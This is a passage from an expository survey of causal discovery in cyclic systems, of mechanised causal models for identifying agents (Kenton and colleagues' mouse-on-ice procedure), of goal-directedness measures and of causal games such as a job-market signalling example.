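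The usual way to prevent this is to require $f$ to be a contraction, meaning it brings any two points closer together by at least some fixed factor. The series then converges, and the equations have exactly one solution for any disturbances. The same holds after any experiment that fixes variables, because replacing some equations with constants leaves a contraction. The solution is also easy to compute by repeatedly inserting the latest values into the right-hand side. In the running example, ten turns of the loop reduce the error to about 0.01% of its initial size. Rescaling the network's weights during training keeps $f$ a contraction.

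Contraction is a stricter condition than having a unique solution, and whether it holds can depend on the units of measurement. If we measure interest in units half as large, the coefficients become $a = 0.25$ and $b = 1.6$. The loop is the same and the product of its coefficients is still 0.4, but $f$ no longer brings every pair of points closer together in ordinary distance.

Sethuraman and Fekri (2025), in *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders*, allow for hidden common causes by letting the normally distributed disturbances be correlated. Their method, DCCD-CONF, alternates between improving the network and graph and improving the estimated covariances of the disturbances. It solves the equations with Broyden's method, a standard root-finding procedure that approximates the slopes instead of recomputing them at each step. They prove that, under assumptions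 that include σ-faithfulness, the best-scoring graph is equivalent to the true one given the experiments. It is still unknown which experiments would single out the true graph in a nonlinear loop with hidden causes.

The tests of DCCD-CONF used random cyclic graphs, mostly with ten variables. The data included observational samples and one experiment on each variable, with 500 samples per setting. DCCD-CONF made fewer errors in the graph than the other methods when the equations were strongly nonlinear, while LLC was slightly better when they were nearly linear. With fewer than three experiments, all the methods performed about equally, so using DCCD-CONF did not make up for the missing experiments.

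A second test used data on 61 genes from 218,331 melanoma cells in which researchers had disabled individual genes. Nobody knows the true graph, so the test measured how well each method predicted held-out data. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better), with standard deviations in brackets. "Co-culture" and "interferon-γ" are conditions in which the cells were grown, and DCDI is a method for acyclic graphs.

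| Method | Control | Co-culture | Interferon-γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCCD-CONF | 1.375 (0.103) | 1.245 (0.039) | 1.235 (0.338) |
| LLC | 1.385 (0.039) | 1.325 (0.029) | 1.430 (0.048) |
| NODAGS-Flow | 1.465 (0.015) | 1.406 (0.012) | 1.504 (0.009) |
| DCDI | 1.523 (0.036) | 1.367 (0.018) | 1.517 (0.041) |

DCCD-CONF has the best average in each column, but its lead over LLC is larger than the standard deviations only in co-culture. The linear LLC also beats the nonlinear NODAGS-Flow in every column, which suggests that allowing for hidden causes mattered more in these cells than allowing for nonlinear responses.

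*SCOUT* (Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri, 2026) drops the requirement that the researcher know which variables an experiment changed. Instead, the program learns a table of possible targets. The method handles soft interventions, which alter a variable's equation or disturbance without cutting it off from its causes. A second neural network lets the disturbances have almost any distribution, but the method assumes no hidden common causes.

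The main tests of SCOUT used nonlinear loops of ten variables. Each test had ten experiments, and each experiment changed one variable and produced 1,000 samples. The score measures how well a method identifies the changed variables. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 for guessing. When the experiments shifted the mean of a variable's disturbance, SCOUT scored 1.00 and backShift scored between 0.86 and 0.96. When they changed the disturbance's spread, both scored at least 0.97. Both did worse when the experiments reversed the sign of the variable's response to its causes. SCOUT scored 0.26 with normally distributed disturbances and about 0.6 with two other distributions, while backShift scored between 0.26 and 0.42.

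With 70 variables and shifted means, SCOUT still scored 1.00, while backShift scored at most 0.03. However, backShift assumes linear equations, and the equations here were nonlinear. Turkoglu and colleagues also used a gene simulator whose equations need not be contractions. There, SCOUT scored 0.98 at finding the targets and backShift scored 0.43, but SCOUT did not fully recover the graph.

### The experiment as a variable

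*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* instead proposes pooling all the data and recording the experimental setting as one or more extra variables. A researcher can then run an ordinary discovery algorithm, such as FCI, on the pooled data. The extra variables can represent a randomised treatment, a change in an equation, or the country where the data come from. The framework assumes that a simple SCM describes the settings and the system together, so it allows cycles.

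Where justified, researchers can also assume that nothing in the system affects the setting, and that the setting and the system have no common cause. The first assumption fails if a doctor examines patients before choosing their treatment. Randomisation is meant to ensure the second. If both hold, researchers do not need to learn how the settings relate to one another.

Suppose one coin flip decides whether the platform promotes a topic, and another decides whether the user gets a message about it from a friend. If the promotion acts directly only on content, and interest depends on the promotion, then content must affect interest. Likewise, if the message acts directly only on interest, and content depends on the message, then interest must affect content. These two mild interventions establish the loop without holding any variable fixed or assuming linear equations. In the linear example,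 they also give the coefficients. A promotion that adds one unit to the recommender's equation raises content by 1.67 and interest by 1.33, and the ratio of the increase in interest to the increase in content is $b = 0.8$.

The argument depends on knowing which variables each coin flip acts on directly. Independence tests cannot determine this for variables in the same loop, because a cyclic graph and its acyclifications imply the same independences.

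A cycle in the pooled graph may also come from combining settings that each have an arrow in only one direction. For example, a car's engine turns the wheels on the way uphill, and the wheels turn the engine on the way downhill.

### When the agent notices

All these methods assume that an experiment leaves some of the equations unchanged. This assumption is reasonable for genes but less so for agents, which may change their decision rules when they notice that something is different.

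Suppose a researcher uses test accounts to randomise interest, but the platform recognises them as automated and shows them mostly generic content. The recommender's coefficient is 0.5 for real users but 0.1 for these accounts, so the experiment gives $a = 0.1$. The researcher combines this with the correct $b = 0.8$ and the ordinary records, and finds that the implied disturbances, $A - 0.1S$ and $S - 0.8A$, have a correlation of 0.40. The researcher would naturally but wrongly conclude that the recommender barely responds to interest and that a hidden cause drives both variables, and nothing in the data would contradict this. In larger systems, conflicting equations from different experiments may warn of a problem. LLC's least-squares step would fit a compromise between them, so the researcher has to check for conflicts separately.

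Users can adapt as well. Suppose that in the month with an irregular supply of videos, users notice the change and respond less to content, so $b$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The variance of content rises by 1.12, but its covariance with interest falls by 0.14. A researcher who knew that the shift was in content and divided the change in covariance by the change in variance would estimate $b$ at −0.13 and conclude that content slightly reduces interest.

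Methods that allow for unknown targets can at least represent this problem by treating the agent's rule as another target of the experiment. But SCOUT scored lowest on experiments that changed how a variable responds to its causes, which is what a new decision rule does. Joint causal inference can include an arrow from the test accounts to content, but independence tests do not show whether the arrow is needed.

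Medical trials have a similar problem with the placebo effect. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* describes a trial in which patients know whether they are getting treatment. Random assignment then determines both who takes the drug and who knows they are under a doctor's care. If that knowledge helps patients and the drug does not, a researcher who records only the drug will credit the drug, even though the assignment was random. Blinding prevents this in a medical trial, and test accounts that the platform cannot recognise would prevent it in a platform experiment. Researchers could also randomise the knowledge separately, for example by telling half of the users in each group that the platform is choosing their content at random, and then compare the slopes.

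However, hiding the experiment is not always right. If a regulator plans to cap content permanently and publicly, the relevant coefficient is the one that describes how users and the recommender behave once they know about the cap. A short, hidden experiment would measure the coefficient from before they adapted. If both sides keep adjusting to each other, their rules may settle into an equilibrium, which needs to be represented with a causal model of a game. The adaptation can also be useful evidence, since experiments on the mechanisms themselves can show which variables are an agent's decisions.

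## How can agents be identified from loops between mechanisms?

Most causal discovery methods need an experiment to leave the equations it doesn't target unchanged, so they fail when agents change their decision rules in response. Kenton and colleagues use this behaviour to identify agents, which they define as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions had different effects on the world. A firm, for example, would set another price if its customers became more sensitive to prices. A rock that exactly fits a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any plug could, but it is not an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

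This definition depends on what a system would do, whereas an earlier one by Orseau and colleagues depends on what it actually does. They count a system as an agent if an objective helps to compress a description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that the rock could pass this test by accident, and that there is almost nothing to compress when a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice.

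### Rules as variables

To express the definition in a causal model, we have to treat the rules themselves as variables. A mechanised SCM therefore contains two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables, which Kenton and colleagues call object-level, describe what happens on one occasion. Each has its own mechanism variable, written with a tilde, whose value is the rule that produces the ordinary variable from its direct causes. Arrows may run between ordinary variables, between mechanism variables, and from each mechanism variable to its own ordinary variable. Cycles may occur among the mechanism variables but not among the ordinary ones.

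Take one turn of the unrolled recommender, $S_1 \to A_1 \to S_2$. The value of $\tilde A_1$ is the recommender's rule, with its coefficient $a$, and the value of $\tilde S_2$ is the user's way of reacting, with its coefficient $b$. Suppose that the platform earns more from users whose interests persist, and that content far from its usual level is costly:

$$U = 0.625\,S_1S_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}A_1^2.$$

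For a given $S_1$, the expected utility of content $A_1$ is $0.625\,b\,S_1A_1 - A_1^2/2$, which is highest at $A_1 = 0.625\,b\,S_1$. The best coefficient is therefore $a = 0.625b$, or 0.5 when $b = 0.8$. If users reacted half as strongly, a platform that knew this would halve $a$, so there is an arrow from $\tilde S_2$ to $\tilde A_1$.

A cycle appears if users also respond to the recommender's rule. Suppose they grow wary of an eager recommender, so that $b = 1 - 0.4a$. The two equations then have the single solution $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$. They form an ordinary cyclic SCM, except that its variables are rules. With a single agent and an environment that does not adapt, the mechanisms form no cycle, but the rules governing an action's consequences still influence the rule for choosing the action.

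Setting the content on one occasion, do($A_1 = 2$), is a post-policy intervention and does not change the recommender's rule. Changing $\tilde S_2$ is a pre-policy intervention, which the recommender can take into account when it chooses a rule. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference with repeated rounds. A mechanism intervention applies in every round, so the agent can learn about it, while an ordinary intervention applies in one round after learning has converged. Measuring a mechanism requires observing many rounds, and measuring it exactly would require infinitely many.

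### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, so its new position ($X$) matches its choice only with probability $p = 0.75$. Otherwise it slides the other way. The cheese is in the right square with probability $q = 0.9$ and in the left square otherwise, and the mouse's utility $U$ is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The ordinary graph is $D \to X \to U$.

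A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,$$

and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. The difference between the two is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, so the best choice flips whenever $p$ or $q$ alone crosses one half:

| p | q | Chance of cheese after choosing right | After choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
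| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |

The mouse's rule responds to the ice and to the cheese's location, which gives the arrows $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$. There are no arrows in the other direction, because the mouse's habits change neither the ice nor where the cheese appears. The last row shows that a small change may produce no response. The experimenter could also miss the arrow from the ice if the cheese were equally likely to be in either square, because the mouse's choice would then make no difference.

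### From experiments to labels

The procedure has three steps:

1. *Find the arrows.* For every ordered pair of variables, ordinary or mechanism, hold all the others fixed, vary the first and check whether the distribution of the second changes. If it does, draw an arrow. This is leave-one-out discovery, and it also works for cyclic models.
2. *Find the terminal arrows.* An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is terminal if it passes two tests. $\tilde V$ must still respond to $\tilde W$ when the variables that $W$ affects stop depending on $W$. And $\tilde V$ must stop responding when the variables that $V$ affects stop depending on $V$.
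3. *Label the ordinary variables.* A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. The rest are chance variables. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect, directly or through others, belong to the same agent.

The first test in step 2 separates what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, so $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ is not terminal. $U$ affects no other variable, so $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ passes the test.

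The second test checks whether the response has a purpose. If the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up, moving the cheese gives it no reason to choose differently, and the arrow from $\tilde U$ is terminal. A mouse that turned toward the smell of cheese by reflex would still do so, so the procedure would not classify its movement as a decision.

For the recommender, the procedure finds a terminal arrow from $\tilde U$. If the weight on persistent interest rose from 0.625 to 1, for example, the best $a$ would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The arrow from $\tilde S_2$ is not terminal, because the platform would ignore $b$ if its earnings stopped depending on tomorrow's interest. There is no arrow from $\tilde S_1$, because the recommender sees today's interest before it acts, so its best rule does not depend on how common each level is.

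Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm for the reverse direction. It uses d-separation to work out these arrows from an influence diagram, without experiments. A modeller can then compare the arrows a proposed diagram implies with those found in experiments.

### Five assumptions and a theorem

The procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate connected group. To check this, connect every decision to each of its agent's utilities that it affects by a path avoiding the agent's other utilities. Each connected group must be exactly one agent, with at least one decision and one utility.
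2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation, given the other agents' rules.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good rules without a reason.
4. Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable any deterministic function of its direct causes.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the procedure returns the true graph, labels every decision and utility correctly, and assigns each to the right agent.

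To see why it finds every decision, suppose a path of arrows leads from a decision to one of its agent's utilities. By assumption 5, the experimenter can make each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision, which is 0 or 1. The agent then chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the utility's rule, the agent chooses 0, which reveals the arrow. Cutting the decision off from its effects makes all decision rules equally good, so by assumption 3 the agent stops responding, and the arrow is terminal.

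Only utilities are labelled as utilities, because once the variables that a non-utility affects stop depending on it, changing its mechanism cannot alter any agent's expected utility. Assumption 4 ensures that only decisions are labelled as decisions, by ruling out non-decisions that adapt for the sake of their effects.

The procedure can find a decision under weaker conditions, but it may then also report false decisions. The model must include a utility or a variable on a causal path to one, and this variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The available interventions must also change the agent's best policy in a way the agent can respond to.

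Kenton and colleagues call the first assumption restrictive and the others more benign. The second and fifth seem more restrictive than this suggests, because few real learners always find the best rule and no experimenter can freely choose how people react to content.

### Where the arrows between rules come from

A mechanised graph does not represent time, but the mouse can adapt only to ice it has already encountered. Kenton and colleagues show how the two fit together using a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. The arm and reward are $X^1$ and $U^1$ in the first round, and $X^2$ and $U^2$ in the second. In the unrolled graph, each arm affects the reward in its own round, and each variable has its own mechanism. The mechanism $\tilde X^2$, which is the rule for choosing the second round's arm, also depends on $X^1$ and $U^1$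 because the algorithm learns from the first round.

This graph is not yet a mechanised SCM, since it has arrows from ordinary variables to a mechanism. Two operations turn it into one:

- Marginalise the first round by removing $X^1$ and $U^1$ while keeping their influence. The path $\tilde U^1 \to U^1 \to \tilde X^2$ becomes the arrow $\tilde U^1 \to \tilde X^2$.
- Merge $\tilde X^1$ with $\tilde X^2$, and $\tilde U^1$ with $\tilde U^2$. Observing a merged node means observing its second-round copy, and intervening on it means setting both copies.

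The resulting graph has an arrow $X \to U$, a mechanism for each variable, and an arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde X$ between the mechanisms. The arrow between the mechanisms is terminal, so $X$ is a decision and $U$ is a utility.

Removing the first round also creates an arrow from $\tilde X^1$ to $\tilde X^2$, because the first rule determines what the learner sees. Merging the two nodes would turn this arrow into a self-loop, which the formalism does not allow, so the merged graph leaves out how the final rule depends on the first.

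It also leaves out how well the mouse learns. Suppose the mouse starts in a random direction, then repeats its choice whenever it finds cheese and switches whenever it doesn't. It goes right with probability $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.7$ in the second round, and with the same probability in every later round. A mouse that tries both directions often enough and keeps count of its successes would eventually almost always go right. Moving the cheese to the left changes how both mice behave, so they have the same merged graph, although only the second comes close to satisfying assumption 2.

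The graph also cannot represent a change that comes too late for the agent to learn from. If somebody moves the cheese only in the second round, the rule for that round does not change. The merged node $\tilde U$ stands for both rounds, so no intervention on it corresponds to this experiment.

### The price of doing without faithfulness

Leave-one-out discovery does not need to assume statistical faithfulness. Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from one variable to another exactly when the second variable's equation depends on the first, and the experiments test this dependence directly. Holding everything else fixed blocks every path except the direct arrow, so effects along two paths cannot cancel.

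The method needs experiments on every variable and every rule. The mouse's model has six variables, so there are thirty ordered pairs to test. To test whether the ice affects the mouse's rule, an experimenter has to hold the other four variables fixed at each combination of their values and compare different versions of the ice. With only deterministic rules, there are 32 combinations, each with four versions of the ice to compare. The search can stop at the first difference, so it takes longest when there is no arrow, because it has to check every combination. More efficient algorithms for cyclic graphs could replace this step, but they usually need stronger assumptions. The theorem also assumes that the distributions under each intervention are known, whereas an experimenter has to estimate them from a finite number of rounds.

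Agents must also notice the interventions. An experimenter can simply tell a person about them, but the mouse needs repeated trials, and most systems trained by reinforcement learning need retraining. An agent looks like the rock if it does not notice a change to its environment, or if it recognises the experiment and prefers to appear inert. Assumption 2 excludes the second case by requiring the agent to optimise its utility in each experiment as if nothing it cared about depended on the experimenter's conclusion.

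Finally, Kenton and colleagues assume that the equations have a unique solution under every intervention, which is a strong requirement when several agents respond to one another. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) instead makes the rule for selecting an equilibrium an explicit part of the model, and an intervention can change that rule. The modeller still has to know the rule.

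Even if the solution is unique, the rules may move away from it, as content and interest do when the recommender reacts too strongly. An experimenter then has no converged rule to measure.

### Two recommenders with the same records

Suppose two recommenders both have a coefficient of 0.5. Engineers fixed one at this value, while the platform retunes the other whenever its users change. As long as $b$ stays at 0.8, the two produce the same data, however many records one collects, and react in the same way if somebody sets a user's interest for a day. They differ only if the users' rule changes permanently. If $b$ fell to 0.4, the first recommender would keep its coefficient and the second would move to 0.25.

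A model with an agent and a model without one can make identical predictions in equilibrium and differ only off equilibrium, when a rule in the environment changes. Records of normal operation therefore cannot establish that a system contains an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a graded measure that does not need mechanism variables. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some degree of competence, than by assuming that it chooses at random. In their version of the example, the mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. They computed the measure for simulated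 agents in a small grid world, whereas they describe Kenton and colleagues' algorithm as theoretical.

They also object that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the drawing that includes them. The reading in terms of repeated rounds partly answers this objection by treating a mechanism as whatever stays the same from round to round unless somebody changes it for all of them. The drawing with mechanism variables also contains information that the other lacks. A mouse that approaches cheese by reflex and one that would turn around if the floor began carrying it the wrong way have the same ordinary graph and the same score of 0.69, so they can be distinguished only by their mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may change in new conditions,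 and suggest that studying interventions could help separate true goals from spurious ones.

Off-equilibrium behaviour can reveal whether something is an agent, and also some of the causal structure of its environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent that learns of each change to its environment and picks a policy in response. If its policies are always close to the best available and an observer knows its utility, then in almost all models that meet certain regularity conditions, the policies determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to that utility. This causal model is exact if the policies are optimal.

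In the icy floor example, suppose the experimenter moves the cheese to the left square with probability $m$, leaves it alone otherwise, and tells the mouse this probability. The cheese is then on the right with probability $0.9(1-m)$, and an optimal mouse switches to the left when this falls below one half, at $m = 4/9$. The experimenter can find this switching point and work out that the original probability of the cheese being on the right is $q = 0.5/(1 - 4/9) = 0.9$, without looking at the cheese.

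### Agents and independent mechanisms

Arrows between mechanisms conflict with the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which much of causal machine learning relies on. The principle states that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing one reveals nothing about the others. In the standard example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law by which altitude affects temperature is the same everywhere. The principle is still commonly used. For example, *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), a paper on the internal features of language models, lists it among its background principles.

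Decision rules violate both parts of the principle. In the running example, changing $b$ changes $a$, and anybody who knows the platform's goal and the value of $b$ can calculate $a$. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for an agent's decision rule and for any mechanism relevant to choosing that rule. They expect the failure to matter in sociological data and data from reinforcement learning agents during training.

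Dependence between mechanisms also matters for methods that discover loops, such as backShift, which requires the coefficients to stay the same while the disturbances shift. Kenton and colleagues hope that their procedure can show where mechanisms depend on each other, so that researchers can avoid using such methods there. The procedure needs many experiments, so it will often be easier to ask whether anything in the system has a reason to adapt.

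### Where does the agent begin?

A thermostat that turns on the heating when a room is cold is not an agent by this definition, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy stays fixed once training ends.

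The platform that adjusts content until interest reaches a target, with $dA/dt = 1 - S$, is a thermostat in this sense. If content began to reduce interest, so that $b = -0.8$, the platform would still add content when interest was low, which would lower interest further. Engineers who noticed this would reverse the sign of the rule. So whether the platform is an agent depends on whether the model includes the engineers.

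Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple systems often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them, although it may look like saving the definition by moving the boundary until an agent appears. Their answer is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on how long the experiment lasts. A system that follows a fixed rule in a day-long test would count as an agent in a test long enough for it to be redesigned.

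The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues describe a blueprint $B$ for a thermometer, the finished thermometer $T$, and whether its reading is correct, $C$:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

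They reply that these results do not contradict each other. If the model includes the blueprint, $\tilde T$ is the process that turns a blueprint into a thermometer. Otherwise, $\tilde T$ describes the kind of thermometer that results, which does respond to a change in the temperature scale. People might naturally describe the same workshop in any of the three ways.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) builds on this admission by arguing that every judgment about agency depends on four choices: where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. For instance, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. The paper leaves open how to make these choices. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of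 the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Some of this relativity is harmless, because it affects all causal graphs. For example, removing the content variable from the model of the recommender turned a loop into a single arrow from the promotion budget to watch time, and both models were correct. Once the variables and interventions are fixed, whether a rule responds to a change is a matter of fact. In practice, however, someone who wants a system to look like a mere tool can leave out the variables that would show it adapting.

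The procedure makes mistakes when its first assumption fails. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that helps a human and shares the human's utility, but must infer the human's preferences from the human's actions. The procedure finds the correct arrows between mechanisms but assigns all the decisions to one agent, because terminal arrows from the shared utility connect them. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this with a different grouping rule, perhaps one based on what each decision-maker remembers.

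The error matters because two agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate. Suppose both get 2 if they both go right, 1 if they both go left and 0 otherwise. If each expects the other to go left, neither gains by going right alone, so both may go left. A single agent controlling both moves would choose right for both.

In another of their examples, the first agent's decision affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's decision affects both utilities. The procedure wrongly labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance variables, because no path of arrows leads from the decision to the utility. The first agent's rule can still affect its own utility by changing the second agent's rule, but the assumptions exclude strategies that rely on this effect.

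### Revising the definition

Recent work has revised the definition more than it has applied the discovery procedure. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) make a utility a function of the variables instead of a node in the graph, because two agents may care about the same thing in opposite ways. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and the other wants as few as possible, separate utility nodes would be logically dependent, and no experiment could change one without changing the other.

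This makes it easy to call anything an agent. A rock, for example, maximises a utility that is always zero, since every outcome is equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish non-trivial agents, whose behaviour must differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Their approach keeps Kenton and colleagues' central idea that agents adapt, but does not require a terminal arrow to identify the goal.

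They also ask when a group of variables amounts to an agent in a coarser model. One of their results rules this out if no mechanism in the group responds to any other mechanism. The group must be able to implement every rule that the coarser model allows. The coarser model must correctly predict the effects of interventions on mechanisms, and it must keep distinct all the situations that the group responds to, because otherwise a fixed rule could seem to adapt when only the mix of situations had changed. So a collection of hard-coded recommenders cannot form a non-trivial agent, however elaborate their joint behaviour, unless the model also includes something that retunes them.

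Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to test whether countries that vote on pollution levels behave like agents. The simulation had five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels with a model in which each country pursues a single goal of its own. The baseline always predicted that pollution levels would stay the same.

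| How a country decides | Error when modelled as an agent | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, in which citizens pay for the effect of their votes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as an agent removes about 95% of the baseline's error under the first system and about 89% under the second. It does not help when a random citizen decides, but no fixed prediction could do well in that case, because the outcome depends on who is chosen. In this test, the modellers supply the form of each country's goal and check how well it predicts, whereas Kenton and colleagues' procedure uses experiments to discover which variables are goals.

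## What happens when several agents settle into an equilibrium?

When a platform tunes its recommender to its users and the users adjust to the recommender, each side's best rule depends on the other's. In the running example, the two rules satisfied $a = 0.625b$ and $b = 1 - 0.4a$, which have a single solution. Many games have several solutions, so the effect of an intervention depends on which one the agents are playing. It also depends on whether they know about the intervention.

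*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents such situations as causal games. A causal game is a causal influence diagram with several agents, where each decision and utility belongs to one agent. Adding mechanism variables turns it into a mechanised game, whose equilibria are the solutions of the cycle between the agents' decision rules.

### A worker and a firm

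The main example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. The firm sees the worker's education but not their temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm's payoff is 3 for hiring a hard worker, -2 for hiring a lazy one, -1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

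In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own rule. This game has three kinds:

| Worker's rule | Firm's rule | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never go to university | Hire all non-graduates; hire graduates with any probability $q$ | 5 |
| Go half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hire all graduates; hire non-graduates with probability 0.8 | 4 |
| Always go | Hire all graduates; hire non-graduates with probability 0.6 or less | 3.5 |

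The second kind is an equilibrium because hard workers and the firm are both indifferent between their options. A hard worker gets $5 - 1 = 4$ from going to university and $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ from staying away. A third of the non-graduates are hard-working, so the firm expects to lose 1/3 whether it hires a non-graduate or not.

The mechanised graph has an arrow from each agent's decision rule to the other's. It has no arrow from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule, because a worker who knows the firm's hiring rule doesn't also need to know the payoffs behind it.

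### Why a query has several answers

A structural equation gives one value for each setting of its inputs, but an agent may have several equally good rules. In the first equilibrium, for example, the firm never meets a graduate, so every value of $q$ is equally good. Hammond and colleagues therefore replace the equation for a decision rule with a rationality relation. For each setting of the mechanisms that the agent takes into account, the relation lists every rule the agent might choose, and this list cannot be empty. The modeller might list only the best responses, or every rule within some margin of the best. An outcome is rational if each agent's rule is on that agent's list, given the other agents' rules.

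When a game has several equilibria, a causal query returns one answer for each, because the model does not determine which one occurs. For example, the worker's expected utility is 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. One can still check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium or in at least one, report the highest and lowest answers, or assign probabilities to the equilibria. Some games in which agents forget relevant information have no equilibrium of the required kind, so a query about them returns no answers.

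Observations can rule out some of the answers. If the worker went to university, the agents cannot be playing the first equilibrium. In the second, a graduate must be hard-working and gets 4. In the third, a graduate gets 3.5 on average. The possible answers are therefore 4 and 3.5. We can rule out more if we observe the worker's rule instead of a single action. If we learn that the worker would always go to university, only 3.5 remains.

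### Hidden and announced interventions

Suppose somebody now sends every worker to university. If the firm has already settled on its rule and does not hear about the change, this is a post-policy intervention. The firm sees a degree and responds as before. In the second and third equilibria it hires every graduate, so the worker gets 5 minus an average cost of 1.5, which is 3.5. In the first it hires graduates with probability $q$, so the worker gets $5q - 1.5$. Hammond and colleagues give the answers −1.5 and 3.5, but $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so every value in between is also an answer.

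If the firm knows about the change before it chooses a rule, the intervention is pre-policy. The firm then knows that temperament can't be inferred from a degree. Hiring a graduate brings it $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0.5$ on average and rejecting one brings −0.5, so it hires every graduate, and the worker gets exactly 3.5.

Hammond and colleagues also consider a lottery that sends half of the workers to university at random. A firm that knows about the lottery hires everybody, and the worker gets $5 - 0.75 = 4.25$. The same calculation for a hidden lottery gives a range:

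| Intervention | Worker's utility if the firm does not know | If the firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Every worker goes to university | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A lottery sends half of them | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

Announcing the intervention removes the uncertainty here because it breaks the cycle. The worker's rule no longer depends on the firm's, and the firm has only one sensible response to the workers it meets.

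The lottery also shows that observing a rule differs from imposing it. Workers don't choose at random like this in any equilibrium of the original game, so conditioning on the rule leaves no answers, while imposing it gives 4.25.

In the recommender example, suppose the platform raises $a$ from 0.5 to 1. Users who do not notice keep $b = 0.8$, so 80% of any change in interest carries over to the next day, up from 40%. Users who know about the new rule become warier, which lowers $b$ to 0.6, so 60% carries over.

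To answer counterfactual questions, we also have to decide whether the equilibrium the agents were playing is evidence of which one they would have played after an announced change. Hammond and colleagues assume by default that it is not, and solve the changed game from scratch. They also describe an alternative that keeps every rule the change could not have affected.

The British home-insurance market provides an example of a pre-policy intervention. Firms charged renewing customers more than new ones, and the regulator proposed to ban this. Firms would know about the ban before setting their prices, and it would limit the pricing rules available to them but let them choose among the rest. In a simplified model with two firms, the ban cuts the average customer's gain from £52 to about £23, because the firms stop offering low prices to attract new customers. One firm charges everybody £288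 and the other charges everybody £250.

However, these prices do not seem to be an equilibrium. Switching costs £38, so the first firm's customers who are willing to switch are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they leave, the first firm would earn more by charging £287 and keeping them. If they stay, the second firm could roughly double its profit by charging its own customers £295, just below the £296 that the policy is worth to them. The example shows how to pose such a question as a causal game, but its figures are weak evidence about the ban.

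### Interventions that only some agents see

Many real changes are known to some agents and hidden from others. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the theory to these cases. They build interventions from four operations:

- fixing an ordinary variable, or replacing the distribution that produces it;
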